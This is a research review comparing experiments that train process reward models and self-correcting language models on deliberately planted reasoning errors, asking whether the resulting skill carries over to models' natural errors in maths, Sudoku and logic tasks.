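| Classifier that cannot see the problem | Apparently not on altered pairs. Tiwari and colleagues removed the problem for two existing scorers. |
| Edit rule held out of training | Apparently not |
| Label-preserving edits | Yes, mostly on models not trained on edits |
| Matched plausibility of numbers | Only indirectly, by training a model to plant errors that are hard to spot |

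Natural errors separate the hypotheses too, because no edit rule left a mark on them.

### Scores that move when nothing important has changed

Researchers have most often tested this with label-preserving edits, and the largest set of results comes from *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, June 2026). They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems from MATH, GSM8K and PRMBench, then plant an error in the middle of half the solutions. After filtering, 4,687 solutions remained.

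Shihab and colleagues then changed the solutions in three ways that should not affect their correctness. They inserted sentences restating progress, reordered independent steps, or added phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition" to the start of steps. They counted a score as inflated if it rose by more than 10% of its original value.

| Step scorer | Restatements added | Steps reordered | Confident phrases added |
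|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |

The 47.6% is the highest rate in the set, and part of it may come from the researchers' decision to average the step scores. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.70. Adding two restatements that score 0.95 each raises it by 12%, to 0.78, although the suspicious step still scores 0.2. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score for the same Qwen model, because it was trained to locate the first error. Under that rule, extra steps can't raise the overall score unless they also change the scores of the original steps.

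Tiwari and colleagues found that the same model hardly reacted to rewording, and differences in method also help to explain why Shihab and colleagues got a different result. Tiwari and colleagues changed words within steps and reported average changes in the score, while Shihab and colleagues added whole steps and counted rises relative to the original score. By the second measure, a faulty solution with a score of 0.10 needs to gain only a little over 0.01 to count as inflated.

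With restatements added, 22.4% of Math-Shepherd's scores rose by more than 10%, but its mean score fell by 0.027. The researchers therefore also measured how closely the scores tracked correctness, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Reordering lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation from 0.38 to 0.23, but inserting neutral filler lowered it by only 0.012. Restatements lowered Qwen's correlation from 0.43 to 0.35.

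The correlation between RLHFlow's scores and correctness was just 0.10 before any change, so the changes could do little to weaken it. RLHFlow's low inflation rates are therefore no sign of quality. A scorer that gave every solution the same mark would pass every label-preserving test, so such tests need wrong steps as well as harmless changes.

Some of the changes also made solutions invalid. Three annotators read 500 of the changed solutions and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid, compared with 3.6% of those with restatements and 1.1% of those with confident phrases. Shihab and colleagues removed invalid cases, but if annotators read only the sample, some broken reorderings probably remain, and a scorer should react to those.

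To check whether the planted errors stood out, people reviewed 200 of the faulty solutions and found that 98% kept the style and formatting of the original. This rules out crude differences, but a model can detect that a number is slightly less probable than it should be, which people don't notice.

Most of these scorers were trained on labelled model-written solutions, not on edits. Math-Shepherd, for example, used Monte Carlo labels. Their sensitivity to form is therefore a general weakness of step scorers, and the results can't show whether training on edits causes, worsens or reduces it. Testing this would require training one copy of a scorer on edits and another on human labels, then making the same harmless changes to the solutions that both copies score.

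### Unusual but valid algebra

*Beyond the Answer Key*, from August 2026, comes closer to that comparison because it tests models before and after training on planted errors. The models judge worked solutions to equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. Some solutions take the usual route, and others include one of the six families of unusual steps described earlier, such as doubling both sides. In each group, a third of the solutions are correct, a third contain a planted error that leads to a wrong answer, and a third contain a planted error but still reach the right answer.

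The researchers trained three open models on 27,000 such solutions, two-thirds of them with unusual steps. In a separate run, they trained each model on 4,000 examples whose explanations Gemini 3 Flash had rewritten. No equation appeared in both the training and test sets. The table gives verdicts on whole solutions, and its last column averages the two kinds of faulty solution.

| Model | Training | Usual and correct: accepted | Unusual and correct: accepted | Unusual and faulty: rejected |
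|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | None | 98.3% | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| | Planted errors | 75.0% | 23.1% | 92.5% |
| | With rewritten explanations | 98.1% | 94.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 93.9% | 16.1% | 71.0% |
| | Planted errors | 49.2% | 57.5% | 88.1% |
| | With rewritten explanations | 86.7% | 85.6% | 20.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | None | 92.2% | 14.7% | 87.8% |
| | Planted errors | 99.7% | 97.5% | 42.8% |
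| | With rewritten explanations | 98.6% | 93.6% | 98.3% |

Before training, the three models rejected between 75.6% and 85.3% of the correct solutions with unusual steps. GPT-OSS rejected 76% of the correct solutions and 72% of the faulty ones, so whether it rejected an unusual solution barely depended on whether the solution was right. The other two models were hardly better.

Strictness about algebra explains only some of these rejections. Two of the six families, which make up a third of the test, can introduce false solutions, so a cautious reader might object to them. Even if GPT-OSS had rejected all of these, it would still have rejected 63% of the solutions whose unusual step was harmless.

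Training on planted errors mostly shifted the models between accepting too many solutions and rejecting too many. GPT-OSS became better at rejecting faulty solutions but no better at accepting unusual correct ones, and it began to reject a quarter of the ordinary correct ones. Phi-4 became more lenient and accepted more than half of the faulty solutions. The researchers ran each training set-up only once, so small differences mean little, but most of these shifts are tens of points.

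Phi-4 with rewritten explanations is the exception, with over 93% in every column. It is the best evidence here that training with planted errors can produce verdicts that depend on correctness rather than form. But the test used the same six families of unusual steps as the training data. Phi-4 may have learned what makes a step valid, or only to recognise six kinds of harmless step and the errors that go with them. Testing on kinds of step left out of training could distinguish these explanations, and the researchers list it as future work.

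### Plausible wrong steps

The opposite failure is to accept a wrong step because it looks right. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) measured this on PRMBench, whose errors come from edits. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95.4% of the correct steps and 69.3% of the wrong ones. ReasonEval-7B, another step scorer, accepted 78.8% of the wrong steps, and GPT-4o accepted 41.8%.

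Agrawal and colleagues partly blame the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, because even a failed solution usually has many good steps before its first error. A scorer that accepted every step would be right nearly three times in four, and the usual classification loss does little to discourage this. The explanation doesn't depend on edit cues, and it suggests why a scorer never trained on edited solutions might still accept planted errors.

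Their remedy, PRISM, trains the scorer on pairs of steps that follow the same earlier text, using the pairwise ranking loss. Training with that loss alone, on 12,000 pairs, cut the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 61.1%. The full method cut it to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. The average of the accuracies on correct and wrong steps rose from 63.0% to 70.1%, so the scorer became not only stricter but also better at telling correct steps from wrong ones.

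To get enough wrong steps, Agrawal and colleagues took a later step from the same solution and labelled it wrong at an earlier point. They chose not to edit correct steps because edits can leave superficial traces that a model may exploit, though they did not test this. After step 1 of the pen solution, for example, the "wrong" next step might be 126 − 40 = 86. That line is true and is the right step later on, so the scorer cannot judge it from its text alone and has to compare it with the steps before it.

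This removes one cue but adds another, because 126 has not yet appeared and a model can learn to penalise any number without a source. It can also produce false labels. The pen solution could correctly start with the pencils, but the method would label 5 × 6 = 30 as wrong if it came first. Agrawal and colleagues discard pairs in which the scorer rates the step labelled wrong above the other, because they consider these pairs too hard to learn from. That may remove some of the false labels, but also the real errors that would be most useful for training the scorer.

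## Does skill with planted errors carry over to a model's own errors?

In the most direct test so far, most of the skill did not carry over. Wu and colleagues taught three small models to notice and repair planted errors while writing a solution. One of the models recognised 94% of planted errors in Sudoku solutions but only 8% of natural ones. Two other lines of work had better results, but one trained its models at a different stage and the other relied on knowing the right answer.

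### Training models to correct themselves

Wu and colleagues took the idea of training on planted errors from self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on correct driving drifted until it straddled the lane boundary, because none of its examples showed how to get back to the middle. Its developers shifted the camera position at random during training and taught the model to steer back. Wu and colleagues hoped that planted errors would similarly teach a model to recover from mistakes in worked solutions, without the resources that reinforcement learning requires.

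The researchers used a 1.5-billion-parameter maths version of Qwen2.5 and 1-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. The tasks were multiplying two random four-digit numbers step by step and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles in which at least one empty cell always has only one possible number. For each model and task, they trained one version on correct solutions alone and another on a mixture of 80% correct solutions and 20% solutions with one to four planted errors at random steps.

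Each planted error took up three steps: the false step, the remark "Ah! I made a mistake", and the original correct step. The loss ignored the false step, so the model read it but did not learn to write it. In multiplication, the false steps came from the six edit rules described earlier, which imitate slips such as a missed carry. In Sudoku, half of the false moves were invalid and half filled a cell that still had several possible numbers. Models trained only on the invalid moves did not learn to correct errors.

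For the test, the researchers cut a solution off just after its first error and let the model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model's next step was the remark, and as corrected if the step after that was right. The natural errors came from the version trained on correct solutions, not from the model under test. This avoids a problem described in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), that a model tested on errors it left uncorrected has a correction rate of zero by construction.

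| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

In multiplication, Qwen kept most of its ability to recognise errors when they were natural rather than planted, but it corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the planted ones. In the other settings, recognition fell steeply. Sampling at higher temperatures did not eliminate the difference between natural and planted errors. For Qwen in multiplication, giving the remark and the correction up to twice their normal weight in the loss had little effect.

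Final answers improved only a little. Multiplication accuracy rose by less than five points for every model. Sudoku accuracy rose by roughly ten points for Qwen and Llama but did not rise for Gemma.

In multiplication, the version of Qwen trained on correct solutions already solved 92% of the problems, so repairing 40% of the errors in the other 8% would add only about three points. Llama solved only 2% of the multiplications, so most of its solutions probably contained several errors, and repairing one would not have corrected the answer.

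Qwen's gain of about ten points in Sudoku is harder to explain. Qwen recognised 8% of its first errors, so correcting them could solve at most 8% of the puzzles it would otherwise fail, which is less than the gain. Unless Qwen often noticed its errors later in the solution, the planted errors must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making bad moves less likely.

### Why matching the errors was not enough

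One possible explanation is that the planted errors did not look like the natural ones. Wu and colleagues checked this for multiplication by collecting 100 faulty solutions from the version trained on correct solutions and applying the edit rules 10,000 times at the first wrong step of each. The rules reproduced the exact wrong step at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 96.0% for Llama and 99.0% for Gemma.

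The rules produced many of the natural errors far more often than once in 10,000 draws. They gave the exact wrong step a probability above 15% for 70% of Qwen's errors and 30% of Gemma's. Of the six rules, practically only the carry rule puts that much probability on a single number, because the program uses it for half of the errors in addition steps and it can often change only one or two columns. So most of Qwen's natural errors must have been missed or extra carries, the type of error it had trained on most. That may be why Qwen kept more of its skill in multiplication than Gemma did.

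Wu and colleagues conclude that the trouble lies in where the errors occur. A model's own errors depend on context: they happen at the particular steps where its calculation goes wrong. The program plants errors at random steps, and a model that solves most problems would have got most of those steps right. Some made-up probabilities show the difference:

| Number written in the step | Model's probability for the right number | Model's probability for the written number |
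|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| Natural error | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A model could catch almost every planted error by rejecting numbers it would not have written itself. This method fails on the model's own errors, because the wrong number is the model's first choice. Redoing the calculation would often fail too, because the model would repeat its mistake. The drop in recognition from planted to natural errors could therefore mean either that the model relies on signs that a number was altered, or that it checks the calculation and gets it wrong again.

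The coverage figures also come from drawing 10,000 errors for the same step, whereas in training the model saw about 100,000 planted errors spread over many different problems. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so when the model made an error, it had almost never seen that error planted in the same problem.

Wu and colleagues first suspected that checking a product is as hard as working it out. They added Sudoku because a solver has to search for a move but can check one by looking at the row, column and box. Recognition fell even further in Sudoku, so the difficulty of checking cannot be the whole explanation. But they measured coverage only in multiplication, and we don't know how closely the planted Sudoku moves matched the natural ones.

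They conclude more broadly that supervised training has to match the model's own errors closely or give the model much more information about what to try instead. They think this helps explain why reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, has worked so well for self-correction. They did not train a model with reinforcement learning on either task, so the comparison relies on other people's results.

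### Recognising an error and correcting it

Qwen recognised 78 of every 100 natural errors in multiplication but corrected only 40, so it admitted 38 mistakes without fixing them. Wu and colleagues report that in such cases a model almost always wrote the same wrong step again. They also report that Qwen repeated the original error in only 25% of the cases it failed to correct, or about 15 errors in 100. These statements conflict for Qwen, because 15 repeated errors can't make up almost all of the 38, but both show that admitting a mistake does not reliably change the next answer.

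The planted errors made correction look easier than it is, because the correct step is usually the one the model would have written anyway. After a natural error, the model has to solve a step it has just failed. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a model may learn separate mechanisms for computing a step and checking it, without learning to use the result of the check to compute the step differently.

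Earlier work found the opposite gap. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote to five kinds of puzzle, including multi-step arithmetic. GPT-4, the best model tested, correctly identified the first error, or that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the errors were.

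When the researchers told PaLM 2 where its first error was, it corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. They deleted the wrong step, sampled up to eight replacements until one differed from the original, and let the model finish. Starting again from a random step corrected 5% to 22%. Arithmetic improved least, with 18% corrected compared with 11% from a random step.

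Differences in method explain much of the disagreement. Tyen and colleagues removed the wrong step and looked for a different one, because the model's new attempt was often identical to the old one. Wu and colleagues left the wrong step in the text and gave the model one attempt to replace it. Tyen and colleagues also counted any correct final answer as a success, even if the replacement step was incorrect.

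Models also treat their own text differently from a user's. *Self-Correction Bench* placed identical planted errors in a user's message and in the model's own answer. Fourteen open models had an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, meaning that they often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct in a user's. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that these models were able to correct their own errors but did not start doing so on their own.

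Prompting a model to reconsider can't fully solve the problem, though. Qwen had learned in training to prompt itself with its own version of "Wait", but in multiplication it fixed only about half of the natural errors it flagged.

### Planted errors in pretraining

Planted errors worked much better in pretraining, the stage where a model first learns to predict text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems. The hard part of each problem was deciding which quantity to work out next. The researchers made the arithmetic easy by keeping every number between 0 and 22, subtracting 23 as needed, so that 17 + 13 = 7.

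The most common mistake was starting on a quantity too early. In the pen problem, this would mean starting on the total number of items before working out how many pens and pencils there were. The program planted such mistakes by naming a quantity the model could not yet calculate, adding a marker that means "go back", and continuing with a correct step. The false step contained only the quantity's name.

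Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so models trained with planted errors saw fewer problems, but they still did better. On one set of problems that took 23 operations, compared with at most 15 in training, accuracy rose from 78% without planted errors to 94% with an error rate of 50% per step. Excluding the false steps from the loss was unnecessary. Models trained with an error rate of 20% went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, so they had not learned to make mistakes all the time.

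The models wrote the test solutions themselves, so these gains concern natural errors. Some of the gain may come from making fewer errors rather than correcting more of them, since final accuracy does not separate the two.

The skill may have carried over here because of the kind of mistake involved. Once a model has named a quantity, it can look back and check whether the numbers it needs are there, but writing a wrong sum gives it no new evidence about the right one.

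Ye and colleagues found signs of this inside models that had trained only on correct solutions. A simple classifier applied to a model's internal state identified with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. When the model had just made a mistake, the classifier correctly labelled the quantity as not ready only about 60% of the time. As in Wu and colleagues' results, detection was worst at the model's own errors, though the pattern was milder. Using the classifier to make a model retry its steps raised accuracy on the 23-operation problems only from 78% to about 80%.

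The stage of training mattered too. Ye and colleagues took models pretrained on correct solutions and fine-tuned them on the planted errors with low-rank adaptation. With a 20% error rate, average accuracy over all their tests was between 85.2% and 92.9%, depending on the settings, compared with 91.8% before fine-tuning and 96.2% for pretraining with the errors. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, reaching 96.9%, but took as much additional text as the pretraining. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned finished models for 10,000 training steps. Longer training might have improved their results, but they didn't test this.

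Ye and colleagues also tried errors that are easier to produce and need only a set of correct solutions. In one version, the program picks a random later step as the false one. In the other, it picks any quantity in the problem that the solution has not yet mentioned. Neither version checks whether the step is wrong. The table gives average accuracy over all the tests. Training without errors gave 91.8%.

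| Planted step | 10% error rate | 20% error rate | 50% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity that cannot yet be calculated | 94.9% | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| A random later step | 95.5% | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| Any quantity not yet mentioned | 92.6% | 93.5% | 88.9% |

At low rates, a random later step worked nearly as well as a guaranteed error, but at 50% it did serious damage. A later step is sometimes a valid next step, and training on these cases often probably teaches a model to abandon correct steps. This is one of the few experiments that show the harm that false labels from an unchecked edit can do.

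### Finding errors when the answer is known

The method in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* kept its lead when the researchers moved from planted errors to natural ones. It attaches a "true" or "false" tag to every step and searches for the tags that best explain the right answer. If x is the problem, z the solution, v the list of tags and y* the right answer, the score of a list is

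$$R(v)=P(v\mid x,z)\;P(y^*\mid x,z,v)$$

The language model supplies both probabilities. Suppose the pen solution says 12 × 8 = 98 and carries the mistake through to 88. If every step is tagged "true", the model should give the right answer, 86, a low probability. Tagging step 1 as false makes 86 more likely. The search starts with a quick guess at the tags, then flips one tag at a time. It always keeps a flip that raises the score. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps one that lowers the score.

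The researchers compared this with showing the model the solution and the right answer and asking it which steps were true. The scores below are for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and show the average share of steps that received the right tag. ProntoQA contains logic puzzles with invented words, and CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions.

| Data | Planted: search | Planted: asking | Natural: search | Natural: asking |
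|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.62 | Not tested | Not tested |

The search also labelled every step correctly in 50% of the natural ProntoQA solutions and 59% of the natural CommonsenseQA ones, while asking did so for none. But the natural test left out GSM8K, the only maths set and the one where the search had been weakest. GPT-4.1 supplied the reference labels, which may contain errors.

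More importantly, the search had not been trained on planted errors, so it had no skill learned from them that could fail to carry over. It also had the right answer, which is evidence from outside the model that the solution contains an error. The models in Wu and colleagues' experiment could rely only on their own calculations.

The search needed the correct answer, so the researchers trained a model to predict the search's tags without it. When half of the statements in ProntoQA solutions were false, using the predicted tags to reverse the false ones raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points. On that model's own solutions, the same correction raised accuracy only from 71.2% to 73.0%, even though this time the tagging model had trained on natural errors. Part of the difference is because the natural solutions had fewer errors to fix. The researchers conclude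 that finding errors is not the only thing limiting accuracy.

### What differs between the experiments

| | Wu and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | *Latent Veracity Inference* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Fine-tuning finished models | Pretraining from scratch | None for the search |
| Planted errors | Wrong numbers, bad Sudoku moves | Quantities named too early | Changed numbers, reversed statements |
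| Extent of training | 10,000 steps | All of pretraining | None for the search |
| Right answer available at test time | No | No | Yes |
| Measure | First error recognised and corrected | Final answers | Share of steps labelled correctly |
| Result on natural errors | Large fall in most settings | Higher accuracy | Lead kept on logic and everyday questions |

Any two of these experiments differ in more than one respect, so they cannot show whether the training stage or the type of error matters more. The Sudoku result suggests that the type of error doesn't fully explain the difference. A premature move in Sudoku resembles a quantity named too early, since the model can check both by looking back at the text, but Qwen still missed 92% of its natural errors on Sudoku.

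### Preference training and step scoring

Wu and colleagues' result concerns supervised self-correction, in which a model has to interrupt its own solution, flag an error and correct it. DPO can succeed even if the model never learns to recognise an error after writing it, provided the rejected steps are ones the model might write.

A step scorer often scores another model's work and may not have the same weaknesses. The critic that Chen and colleagues trained partly on planted errors got better at judging other models' natural errors, and Chi and Wang's scorer improved somewhat on maths after training only on altered logic. A scorer built from the same base model as the solver may do worse, because it could also rate the solver's wrong numbers as plausible.

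Some newer methods place the planted error in the text that the model starts from. *Pigeonholing* (2026) uses DPO to train models to ignore mistakes earlier in the context. When the test context contained earlier errors from the model's own side, accuracy was 34% higher than with ordinary DPO. This measures recovery from a bad start, mostly on general reasoning questions, rather than the ability to find the faulty line in a sum. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes a similar approach for maths, in which a model continues from a first step with one planted error and reinforcement learning rewards it for a correct final answer.

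The multiplication task would suit a direct test of DPO and step scoring, because a program can check every step and collect natural errors cheaply. The rejected steps would come from three sources, always paired with the correct step:

- wrong numbers made by an edit rule, at random steps
- wrong numbers made by an edit rule, at steps the model gets wrong
- the model's own wrong numbers, at those same steps

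A fourth copy of the model would be fine-tuned further on the correct steps only. If the second source worked as well as the third and both beat the first, where an error occurs would matter more than how natural the wrong number looks. Developers could then keep using simple edit rules, as long as they first found where the model fails.

For DPO, the researchers would measure final accuracy on new problems, and the probability of the right number at the steps where the original model went wrong. For step scoring, they would train scorers on the same three sources and test them on natural errors from the scorer's own base model and from other models. They would sort these errors by the probability that the scorer's base model assigns to the wrong number. A scorer that has only learned to reject improbable numbers should do well on errors with improbable numbers and badly on the rest.

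A scorer with weak arithmetic would show the same pattern, so the researchers would also give the base model each sum in isolation. If the base model gets the sum right but the scorer still accepts the wrong number, weak arithmetic is not the reason. A fairly small test would do, because a model that solves 92% of problems produces about 800 faulty solutions in 10,000 attempts, enough to measure a detection rate near 50% with a standard error under two percentage points.
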